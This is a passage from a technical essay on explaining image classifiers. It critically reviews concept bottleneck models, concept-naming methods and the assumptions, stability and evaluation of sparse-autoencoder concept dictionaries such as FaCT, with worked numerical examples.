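Training a model on the species and the concepts together rewards accurate class predictions. When Saralajew and colleagues trained BagNet-33 this way, the share of species recovered from its scores rose from 43% to 55% and its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, as expected from the leakage argument.

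The length of the feature vector can also carry class information, because the scores of a standard CBM are ordinary weighted sums. In one such model, the lengths of the feature and weight vectors explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores, so a long feature vector tended to activate many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths removed this effect but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

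### Do the scores depend on the right part of the picture?

A small patch guarantees that the evidence for a concept is local, but it may still be the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the strongest patch for each concept lay near the part that the concept describes. With class-level labels, which are the same for every picture of a species, it lay near the right part 80% of the time for head concepts and only 18% for body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, so it also predicts the labels for the wings and tail well.

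Training on the annotations of individual pictures gave a better balance between head and body, with the strongest patch in the right place 59% of the time for the head and 46% for the body. It was in the right place only 8% of the time for tails and 4% for legs.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested models without such patches. They blanked out either a concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept and measured the average change in the first concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model uses the right region, the score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

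| Dataset and model | Own region blanked | Unrelated region blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB), label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO), standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes, standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On birds, it made almost no difference which region Raman and colleagues blanked. In one picture, covering the tail left the prediction for tail colour unchanged, and they conclude that the model infers this colour from the body and head. The CEM in the audit behaved similarly. Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone inspecting the scores would have had little chance of finding out why.

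The artificial shapes help explain the result for birds. Each position in these pictures contains a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so a model can't infer one shape from another. The standard CBM used mostly the right region on these pictures, so correlations between concepts seem to cause much of the problem on CUB. Raman and colleagues also prove that a predictor can achieve low error for a concept without using its region if other concepts correlate with it strongly enough. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more consistent between pictures with the same true value, which fits this explanation.

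The CEM reacted almost equally to both regions even when the shapes were independent, so correlation can't be the whole problem. Raman and colleagues consider CEMs a possible remedy because they did better on another test, which searches for the most damaging change outside a concept's region. Such changes could move a standard CBM's scores by the full range of 0 to 1, and a CEM's by 0.72. As with the boxes of prototype networks, the most damaging change shows what can influence a score rather than what normally does. The CEM did worse on the blanking test, which is more relevant to how far we can trust an explanation of an ordinary picture.

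Label-free models are no better at tying concepts to the right image regions, at least on birds. This isn't surprising, since CLIP scores the picture as a whole. If "curved beak" fits most pictures of a species, a high score for that concept may only mean that the picture resembles the species.

### Adding names after discovery

The alternative is to find concepts without a list and name them afterwards. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this for FaCT with CLIP-Dissect, a method by Oikarinen and Weng (2023). It runs a collection of pictures through both the network and CLIP, and chooses the word whose match with the pictures, according to CLIP, rises and falls most like the concept's activation. They took their words from a list of common English words, and applied the method to the six concepts from the basketball picture that FaCT had labelled "volleyball":

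| Description by the researchers | Name from CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|
| Ball | "balls" |
| Jersey | "jerseys" |
| Person in a sports shirt | "rugby" |
| Limbs | "flexible" |
| A concept associated with volleyball | "volleyball" |
| A concept associated with basketball | "basketball" |

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues conclude that FaCT's concepts are well suited to automatic naming. The table supports this only in part. "Balls" and "jerseys" are good names. "Rugby" is misleading because it suggests that the network confused the picture with a third sport, and "flexible" isn't something one can point to in a picture. "Volleyball" may be accurate, but it explains little about why the network predicted "volleyball", because the concept could be a net, a pose or a kind of court. A person had also chosen each name as the best of three suggestions, so the table leaves out worse ones.

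The mistake with "rugby" is understandable because pictures of rugby contain people in sports shirts, so the word and the concept occur together across a collection of pictures. CLIP-Dissect searches for this kind of correlation, which also caused the bird models' errors about tails.

But a bad name causes much less trouble in FaCT than in a CBM, because FaCT computes each concept's contribution without using its name. Renaming a concept from "rugby" to "sports shirt" leaves every number and heatmap the same, and people can check the new name against the example pictures.

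The main obstacle is the number of concepts. Nobody will carefully check 16,384 names, so Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, first reduce the dictionary to the concepts that a task needs. They start with a frozen network, a sparse autoencoder trained on its features, and a conventional classifier on the same features, which they call the teacher. Their method adds one concept at a time. In each round, it predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far and calculates the remaining error R. It then scores each candidate concept j by

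s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the concept's activation in every picture. Suppose there are four pictures and one output, with remaining errors of −1, −1, 1 and 1. A concept that is active only in the last two pictures, with an activation of 1 in each, scores 2/√2, or about 1.41. A concept that is equally active in all four scores 0, so the method chooses the first. To save time, it scores only concepts that are active in places where the teacher finds evidence and the current selection doesn't.

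On average over six image datasets, AnyBottle selected 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Random selection used 231 concepts and fell 2.1 points short. The final classifier can also stop before using all the selected concepts. It reached more than 90% confidence that one picture showed a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a difficult picture of an ice bear.

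With so few concepts, researchers can use a slower, more careful method to name them. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that can generate or edit pictures to test, for example, whether a concept responds to a colour or a shape. This is a better test than correlation because it changes one property at a time. They still want a person to check the names, and how to verify the agent's proposals is still an open question.

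AnyBottle selects concepts from a fixed list of directions rather than a list of words. It can't select a concept that the autoencoder failed to learn, even if the teacher relies on it. Because it selects concepts that reproduce the teacher's outputs, it will also reproduce the teacher's shortcuts. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Unlike FaCT's contributions, AnyBottle's explanations describe a new classifier that imitates the teacher and may reach the same answer from different evidence.

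### Starting from the words

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, put the words at the beginning while leaving the classifier unchanged. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers" for a cat. To locate a phrase, their method draws a small red circle at each of 7 × 7 positions in turn and has CLIP compare the marked picture with the phrase. This gives a matrix S with one row per position and one column per phrase. CRAFT learns both the amounts and the directions of its concepts, but Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) keeps S fixed and learns only the directions W:

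minimise ½‖A − SWᵀ‖² with W ≥ 0

where A contains the classifier's own activations at the same positions.

LAD performs surprisingly well for such a restricted method. On 500 ImageNet classes, it scored 0.902 for concept deletion, between CRAFT's 0.808 and FACE's 0.939. When Akash and colleagues let the factorisation also learn the amounts, the score fell to 0.507. On retinal photographs, where signs of disease occupy small areas, LAD scored higher than FACE, 0.954 to 0.863.

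Akash and colleagues conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. The directions evidently matter, but the deletion score doesn't measure whether their names are right. If we swapped the names "green eyes" and "whiskers" after the fit, every deletion result would stay the same. Fitting the cat pictures with phrases for an electric guitar would be a more informative control. If the score stayed near 0.9, most of the benefit would come from fixing the amounts rather than from the meaning of the words.

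Another reason to check the names is that LAD no longer uses CLIP's maps when it is given a new picture. It estimates the amount of each concept from the classifier's activations and the learned directions. Akash and colleagues show that these amounts differ considerably from CLIP's original scores, and take this as evidence that the classifier determines which concepts remain. They may be right, but each concept's name came from CLIP's map, so the more the amounts differ from CLIP's scores, the less reason we have to believe that the name still applies.

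LAD and ConEx both start from a language-based list of concepts for each class, so both would probably miss the horse classifier's watermark. The watermark would still cause activations, and the fit would have to leave them unexplained or assign them to a listed concept such as "grassy field". If it assigned them to a listed concept, the omission would produce a kind of leakage, and the explanation would present the wrong reason as certain.

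Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, rely even more on a given vocabulary. Experts supply the concepts and logical rules for their system, FLUENT. A green metallic sweat bee, for instance, has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Separate predictors estimate which concepts are present, and FLUENT scores each rule using the predictors' outputs, the classifier's label, and the known error rates of the predictors and the classifier.

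A simplified case with two rules shows how this works. Bumblebees must lack dense hair on the hind legs, and hairy-leg bees must have it. The classifier says "bumblebee", as it does for 90% of bumblebees and 20% of hairy-leg bees. The concept predictor reports dense hair, as it does for 70% of bees with such hair and 20% of those without. If half of all bees have dense hair, the scores are

bumblebee rule: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09

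hairy-leg rule: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07

FLUENT would choose the bumblebee rule with a confidence of 0.09/0.16, or 56%. The explanation would include "no dense hair on the hind legs", although the predictor's output indicated such hair. This is a sensible way to combine unreliable evidence about the bee, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. FLUENT is therefore more useful to a student who wants to learn how experts identify bees than to an engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

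### Does naming bring the assumption back?

Changing the words available to CLIP-Dissect would not change FaCT's contributions, and AnyBottle would select the same concepts with a different vocabulary, so the vocabulary doesn't restrict what these methods' explanations can measure. LAD, however, would find different directions with a different list of phrases, and FLUENT could not produce explanations without its experts' rules. LAD and FLUENT therefore reintroduce the assumption that someone can list the relevant concepts beforehand.

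Reading the names can bring back a milder form of the assumption. CLIP-Dissect picks the best match from its list even when every match is poor, so it names a concept even when no name on the list fits. Readers will probably pay more attention to "jerseys" than to the pictures behind it, and may accept "rugby" without looking at the pictures. Naming tools would be more helpful if they could leave a concept unnamed when nothing fits. With FaCT, one could then add up the contributions of the unnamed concepts and report how much of a logit the available words don't describe.

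## What do learned concept dictionaries assume?

Every autoencoder's design determines some things about its concepts before training starts. This includes the sparse autoencoder in FaCT, which learns its concepts without a vocabulary. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues write that they put no restrictive assumptions on these concepts, and FaCT does avoid the four assumptions they object to, which concern size, parts, classes and lists.

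### Directions, counts and positions

| Assumption in FaCT | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A concept is a direction | If "yellow" is (0.8, 0.6), then (1.6, 1.2) is twice as much yellow, not another colour | Geometric |
| Activations are never negative | "Bright" and "dark" need separate entries, even if they point in opposite directions | Geometric |
| Few concepts are active at once | At most 16 of 16,384 concepts describe a position | Numerical |
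| The limit k is the same everywhere | A patch of plain sky has the same limit as a crowded shop window | Numerical |
| The dictionary has a chosen size | A small dictionary might have one "dog muzzle" where a larger one has several, for different breeds | Numerical |
| The autoencoder encodes each position separately | "Two wheels" can be a concept only if earlier layers have already combined both wheels in one position's vector | Spatial |
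| There are no biases | Doubling a feature vector cannot change which concepts are active | Geometric |

None of these assumptions is semantic, since none involves a part, a class or a word. Only the separate encoding of positions is spatial, and it doesn't limit a concept's size in the image, because one feature vector can depend on a large area. The fixed k is only an upper limit on the number of active concepts, because the ReLU step removes negative scores.

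Because the encoder has no biases, doubling a vector f doubles its scores from Ef to 2Ef. The signs and the ranking stay the same, so the same concepts are active at twice the strength. This assumption suits a B-cos network fairly well, because its layers scale in the same way. It would be riskier in an ordinary network, where biases could make the later layers respond quite differently to a short vector and a long one.

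### Concepts that one design finds and another misses

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each autoencoder design favours concepts with a particular geometry. They describe the encoder's last step as moving the scores to the nearest allowed point. ReLU allows any vector without negative numbers, and TopK also requires that at most k of the numbers be above zero. The allowed points determine the region of activation space in which a concept can be active. With ReLU, or its variant JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each concept, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, a concept must also have one of the k highest scores, so its region is closer to a wedge around its direction.

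Suppose a layer has two channels, and three concepts produce the activations (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). The dictionary has one direction for each:

| Activation | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0.707, 0.707) | Score for (0, 1) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0 | First direction |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | Second direction |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 2.83 | 4 | Third direction |

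A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 assigns each of the three activations to its own concept, but a ReLU autoencoder can't isolate the middle activation, (2, 2), with a single entry. Because (2, 2) lies halfway between the other two, its score in any direction is the average of theirs, so it can't be positive unless at least one of theirs is. The second direction, for example, gives all three activations the same score, so no threshold separates them.

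Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove the general rule that a single ReLU entry can separate a concept from everything else only if their convex hulls don't touch. (A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points.) Several entries together can distinguish more concepts than one can. For example, if one entry is active when the first channel exceeds 1 and another is active when the second does, both are active only for (2, 2). But a person who inspects the entries one by one would see two mixed concepts and might never notice the third. Even a combination fails if other examples lie inside the concept's hull, as they would for a ring-shaped concept with another concept in the middle. These theorems concern what an autoencoder can represent, and training may not find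 such a representation.

TopK has a different weakness. It gives every concept the same number of directions, k, but some concepts need more than others. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of points, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and treated each cluster as a concept. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active entries to each cluster. If real visual concepts were like these clusters, FaCT's usual limits of 16 and 32 would be enough only for the simpler ones.

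The researchers' alternative, SpaDE, compares an activation with learned points by distance instead of scoring it along directions. If two concepts lie at (1, 1) and (3, 3), FaCT's autoencoder can't give them separate entries, because one point is a multiple of the other. An autoencoder with biases might be able to, and SpaDE can by putting a learned point at each. In a two-dimensional test, Hindupur and colleagues used the F1 score, which is 1 if an entry is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate and at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't. SpaDE scored 1 for both. TopK was mediocre on both, so it doesn't always do as well as in my three-point example.

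Hindupur and colleagues found a similar ranking on DINOv2 features of pictures from ten ImageNet classes, where SpaDE's best entries matched four classes perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it treats each class as a concept. An entry for "fur" shared by several dog breeds would score poorly, although it may be what the network uses. They acknowledge that they studied mutually exclusive concepts, that SpaDE has its own assumption about distances, and that it can split concepts too finely. They don't propose it as the best design for every purpose.

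*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws the same contrast between directions and points. Non-negative combinations of directions fill an unbounded cone, whereas a method that treats concepts as points keeps its reconstructions in the bounded region between those points. Concepts can also be curves. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary of directions can cover this circle with a group of entries, but then no single entry represents the concept, and the concept's contribution to an output is spread over the group.

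### Does training beat random directions?

Nobody knows what the right concepts are in a real network, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

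When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic data, in which some directions were far more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. So a dictionary can reconstruct the data well and still be largely wrong. The result is somewhat encouraging for FaCT, which uses TopK, but it also suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

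Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model, and kept part of each autoencoder random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values drawn to match the spread of the real activations. Another let each decoder direction move from its random starting point, but kept the cosine between the two at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's directions at random values.

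| Autoencoder (BatchTopK, about 160 active entries) | Variance explained | Accuracy of predicting a property from one entry | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on the prediction test. The editing test swaps entries between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the country but not the other facts about the city. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe entries and use the descriptions to predict where those entries would be active. On this last test, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one close to its random start scored 0.88.

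The first two versions were not fully random, because their encoders trained freely and the encoder determines when an entry is active. In the second version, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so this version could still learn a good deal. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the second cosine from 0.6 to 0.31, yet the scores for prediction and editing only fell to 0.637 and 0.681, so this freedom to learn doesn't explain the whole result. The fixed encoder is the strictest control for interpretability, and only about 30% of its entries had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

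Across models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at prediction in 21 and at editing in 20. But if a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well, a high score is weak evidence that the entries are the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders, which seems fair.

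Their evidence about vision is much more limited. They compared example pictures for trained and random autoencoders on CLIP and found clearer concepts after training in layers 3 and 9, but many concepts in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. For FaCT, a random dictionary would be an informative control because its concept contributions would also add up exactly to the logit. Accuracy would probably fall, and the comparison would show how much worse the concept deletion curves and example pictures are.

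Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders for vision more systematically in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a network's activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each of which a person can interpret. Training can encourage directions that are numerous, nearly perpendicular and rarely active together, but this does not guarantee that people can interpret them.

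To measure it, they divided pictures into patches and had one model caption each patch. A language model read the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated an entry, and guessed the concept. It then used this guess to predict the entry's activation on every patch of ten other pictures, five of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. They tested DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer on bird pictures, 100 ImageNet classes and a collection of everyday objects. They also checked the score in a user study.

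The usual measures, including reconstruction, sparsity and how much the directions overlap, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. So showing that a dictionary is sparse and reconstructs well doesn't establish that it is interpretable. The new score is also limited by the captions. If they never mention a concept, such as a faint curve, the language model can't guess it, however consistent the entry is. Chiaburu and colleagues note that the size of the captioned patches strongly affects the explanations.

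### Concepts near the cutoff

Under TopK, a tiny change in the scores can remove a concept altogether. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when the meaning of the input stays the same. They paraphrased texts and checked which entries of an autoencoder for GPT-2, an older language model, remained active. Common entries nearly always did. Rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, often didn't, and the choice of k made a large difference:

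| Active entries (k) | Rare entries that survive a paraphrase | Inputs with a very narrow gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The average survival rate barely changed with dictionary size, staying between 57.0% and 58.9% as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 entries. A larger k improved the reconstruction, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have led to the least reliable setting. Active entries closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it only 0.6%. An extra training term that keeps entries above their closest competitors raised the survival rate of rare entries by 8.8 percentage points.

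Some of the losses may be correct, since a rare entry might represent a particular word that the paraphrase replaced. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to images. But FaCT needed a k of 64 at one transformer layer to preserve accuracy. An image test would be easy to run by cropping or brightening pictures slightly and counting how many of the leading concepts remain.

The cutoff also affects the links between early and late concepts. With the four encoder outputs from the earlier example, (3.1, 0.4, −0.8, 1.7), and k = 2, the cutoff keeps the first and last concepts. If an early concept supplies 1.5 of the last output, and deleting it changes no other output, the last output falls to 0.2 and the second concept, at 0.4, takes its place. A prediction that keeps the original selection would give 0.2 for the last concept and 0 for the second, but the actual values are 0 for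 the last and 0.4 for the second.

In language models, deleting one autoencoder entry usually changes which entries are selected in the autoencoder one layer later. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on small Pythia models and found that the selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In those cases, the entries that came in or dropped out accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. An attribution graph, which links entries across layers but keeps the original selection, had a median error of 0.739 on one pair, where predicting no change would score 1. Reapplying the TopK rule to the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

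Better predictions of the entries did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour. On a grammar test, the corrected graph predicted the output less accurately, because swapping entries changed the reconstruction more than the model's own activations changed. In Li's experiments the autoencoder only describes the model, whereas in FaCT the later layers receive the reconstruction itself, so swapping concepts affects the logit. Deleting "curve" and running the network again would therefore show what happens without it. The 2.9% that "curve" contributes to "wheel" is exact for the original picture, but it doesn't show which late concepts would replace one that dropped out.

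### Do two runs find the same concepts?

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how different they are. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine, and called this average the stability. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions. They compared four runs on DINOv2 that differed only in their random seed:

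| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

An average stability of about 0.5 doesn't by itself show that roughly half the concepts survive and half are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it. Two pairs with cosines of 1 and 0.08 have the same average as two pairs with cosines of 0.54, but in the second case no concept survives intact. At least one important concept did change between runs, since the second most important entry for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine of 0.58 with its closest match in another.

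The proposed remedy requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the activations (4, 0) and (0, 2) give the direction (1, 1.5). Averaging over millions of activations would be too slow, so the method uses 32,000 cluster centres instead. The relaxed version in the table lets each direction deviate slightly from such an average. It reconstructs almost as well as TopK and is far more stable.

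This adds the assumption that concept directions are averages of activations, which can be wrong. For example, if two crops have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), no average of them gives the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1). If those directions were the true concepts and every picture mixed them, the unrelaxed method could find only mixtures, possibly the same ones in every run. The published code also starts each dictionary at the cluster centres, so runs that share their centres start from the same point, which may explain some of the agreement.

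Separate evidence suggests that the constraint helps. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and checked whether any single dictionary entry could detect a given object. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 94.5% for the relaxed version and 81.4% for ordinary TopK. This task is easier than finding the concepts in natural photographs, because the objects were distinct and the dictionary had exactly one entry per object.

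The 0.542 is not a fair comparison for every claim about stability. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained dictionaries with a k of 8, 16 and 32, and comparing these would test whether the same concepts appear when k changes. Runs with different k might share a random seed, which could make them more alike than the four runs on DINOv2, while the change of k could make them less alike. FaCT's dictionaries are also at least four times as large as the 2,000-entry dictionaries behind the table, and they describe a different kind of network. Comparing FaCT with the 0.542 would require keeping k fixed and changing only the seed.

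### Exact relative to one dictionary

Suppose the feature vector at one position is (4, 3), and the later layers give its two channels weights of 1 and 0.5. The logit is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct this vector perfectly:

| Dictionary | Concept | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Yellow" | (1, 0) | 4 | 4.0 |
| First | "Panel" | (0, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |
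| Second | "Yellow" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second | "Yellow panel" | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 5.5 |

Both sets of contributions add up exactly to 5.5. "Yellow" contributes 73% of the logit in the first dictionary and nothing in the second, although its direction is the same in both. The later layers receive the same vector either way, so their computation and the network's accuracy can't show which division is better. A deletion test wouldn't show this either, because deleting "yellow" lowers the logit with the first dictionary and leaves it unchanged with the second, which matches each dictionary's own contributions.

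As with pixels, an exact total can be divided in more than one way. The 4.3% that "yellow" contributes to "school bus" is exact for the dictionary in that FaCT model, but another dictionary with the same accuracy might give 2% or 8%, or have no entry for yellow at all. Fel and colleagues compared directions, not contributions, so their results don't show how large such differences would be in practice. Li's work on language models suggests that these differences could matter. An attribution graph that he transferred from one training run to another lost much of its content when each run kept only its own selected entries.

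Some results depend less on the choice of dictionary. The contribution of each position to the logit depends only on the reconstructed vector and the later weights, so it would be the same for both dictionaries in the example. The total contribution of a group of related concepts should also vary less than the contribution of any one of them. Since FaCT keeps the B-cos network fixed, a researcher could train five autoencoders with different seeds and report the range of contributions for concepts that appear in all five. I would trust a range of 3% to 5% across five runs much more than a single figure of 4.3%.

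### Are these assumptions weaker than a patch size or a list?

A defender of FaCT could reply that every method assumes something, and that requiring a concept to be a direction is much less restrictive than requiring it to be a patch or a word. This is largely right about what a concept can represent. A direction can stand for a shoreline, a jersey that two sports share, or a watermark that nobody thought to list.

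FaCT is less convincing about geometry, because its assumptions are different from those of a prototype network, not simply weaker. ProtoPNet and DisParQ compare features by distance, so they can give separate prototypes to (1, 1) and (3, 3), which point in the same direction. FaCT's autoencoder cannot separate them this way.

The reply also claims that these assumptions are easier to test. In one sense they are, because a researcher can change k, the dictionary size or the seed and measure the effect without relabelling any pictures or retraining the classifier. FaCT's accuracy also falls if the dictionary misses something the classifier needs, whereas a class-by-class search provides no such signal. But good accuracy doesn't show that the entries are the right ones, as the experiments with artificial data and random directions show. A fixed list is easier to inspect, because anyone can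 read it and notice that "watermark" is missing, while nobody can tell from looking at 16,384 directions that the autoencoder has merged two concepts.

I think the reply is a good reason to prefer a learned dictionary when the aim is to discover what a classifier uses. But it doesn't justify calling the entries "the concepts of the model" based on one training run.

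## How can unrestricted concepts be judged, and do people understand them?

A dictionary entry is useful in an explanation only if it marks the same kind of thing across pictures. Large dictionaries need automatic measures of this consistency, and older measures compare concepts with object parts that people have outlined by hand.

### Overlap with labelled parts

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. An evaluator keeps the strongest region of a concept's heatmap and measures its IoU with the object parts outlined in a dataset such as PartImageNet, which uses ImageNet photographs. By this standard, a good concept overlaps closely with a labelled part.

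This only works if every concept corresponds to a labelled part. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show FaCT concepts that consistently mark grass, helmets, floral dresses and a ship's mast, but PartImageNet has no outlines for these. The grass concept therefore looks as inconsistent as one that highlights random pixels.

Labels can also be too coarse. FaCT has a concept for the windows of a minivan and another for the blaze, the white stripe on a dog's face. The annotations don't label either part separately. If the windows cover 20% of an outlined car body, a concept that marks them perfectly has an IoU of only 0.2 with that outline.

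One way to avoid marking down unlabelled concepts is to start from the labels and look for a concept that fits each one. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, do this for a model that describes each patch of a picture with an average of 12 concepts from a dictionary of 8,192. CFM takes patch features from CLIP, smooths them so that similar patches have similar features, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result. (All four researchers behind FaCT also worked on CFM.)

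Locality and consistency both measure the overlap between concepts and labels. Locality uses the best-fitting concept for each label in each picture, while consistency uses a single concept per label across all the pictures where both occur. On PartImageNet, CFM scored 44.3 out of 100 for locality and 15.3 for consistency. Some concept usually fits a part fairly well in a given picture, but often a different concept fits it in the next.

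Including a grass concept in a dictionary neither raises nor lowers these scores, so we can't use them to judge whether the unlabelled concepts are any good.

### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replace the human labels with DINOv2 features. Their C²-score is high if the regions that a concept highlights have similar DINOv2 features, whatever those regions contain.

The first step is to describe what the concept highlights in one picture I:

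e(I) = Σₚ aₚ dₚ

Here dₚ is DINOv2's feature vector at pixel p, and aₚ is that pixel's share of the concept's positive attribution, so the shares add up to 1. DINOv2 produces only one vector per patch, so a separate tool, LoftUp, estimates vectors for the individual pixels. LoftUp makes the vectors of even unrelated pixels somewhat similar, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the dataset's average vector.

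The second step compares every picture with every other one:

consistency = Σ s(I) s(J) cos(e(I), e(J)), over all ordered pairs with I ≠ J

where s(I) is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on picture I. Pictures in which the concept is strongly active therefore count more.

Take a concept that is equally active in three pictures, so that each has a share of 1/3, and suppose the three cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order, with a weight of 1/9:

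2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 9 = 0.533

If DINOv2 gave the three regions identical embeddings, every cosine would be 1, but the result would be only 6/9, or 0.667, because the formula leaves out the three pairs that match a picture with itself. With n equally active pictures, the maximum is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five pictures and 0.98 for fifty.

This matters for rare concepts. The evaluation uses the 5% of pictures that activate a concept most, or at least ten if that many exist, and drops concepts that are active in fewer than five. A concept with five pictures can therefore never score as well as a common one. Unequal activations lower the maximum further. If one picture has 90% of the activation and another has 10%, the maximum is 0.18. Dividing the consistency by 1 − Σ s(I)² would solve the problem. In the earlier three-picture example, this gives 0.533/0.667 = 0.8, the average of the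 three cosines.

### Subtracting a random concept

Methods such as CRAFT have an advantage on this measure because they evaluate each concept on pictures of a single class. Any two photographs of basketball have a lot in common, so even a meaningless concept would look consistent. To measure the advantage, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave every picture a random map and calculated how consistent these maps were. The consistency was 0.0005 over all ImageNet classes and averaged 0.4008 within a class. The C²-score is the average consistency of a method's concepts minus the matching random value.

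The correction is necessary, but it creates a new imbalance. A perfect class-specific concept can't score much above 0.6, because the correction subtracts 0.4 from its score, while a perfect shared concept can score close to 1.

It also treats similar concepts differently. Some of FaCT's shared concepts, such as "ping-pong ball", are active almost entirely in one class. If such a concept highlighted random pixels in pictures of that class, its consistency would be about 0.40, and subtracting 0.0005 would barely change the score. The same concept in a CRAFT list would score about zero. This is partly justified, because FaCT's dictionary selects the pictures, whereas CRAFT starts with pictures of one class. But the score then combines two abilities, selecting similar pictures and marking similar content within them. Drawing the random maps on each concept's own pictures would separate the two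 abilities.

### FaCT's scores

| Network and layer | B-cos channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block (ImageNet) | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, block 3 of 4 (ImageNet) | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, block 3 of 4 (CUB-200) | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last block (CUB-200) | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The B-cos channels come from the same networks without the autoencoder. These comparisons are the most informative because both sets of concepts are shared between classes and have exact pixel maps. The dictionary is clearly better than the raw channels, and using it lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

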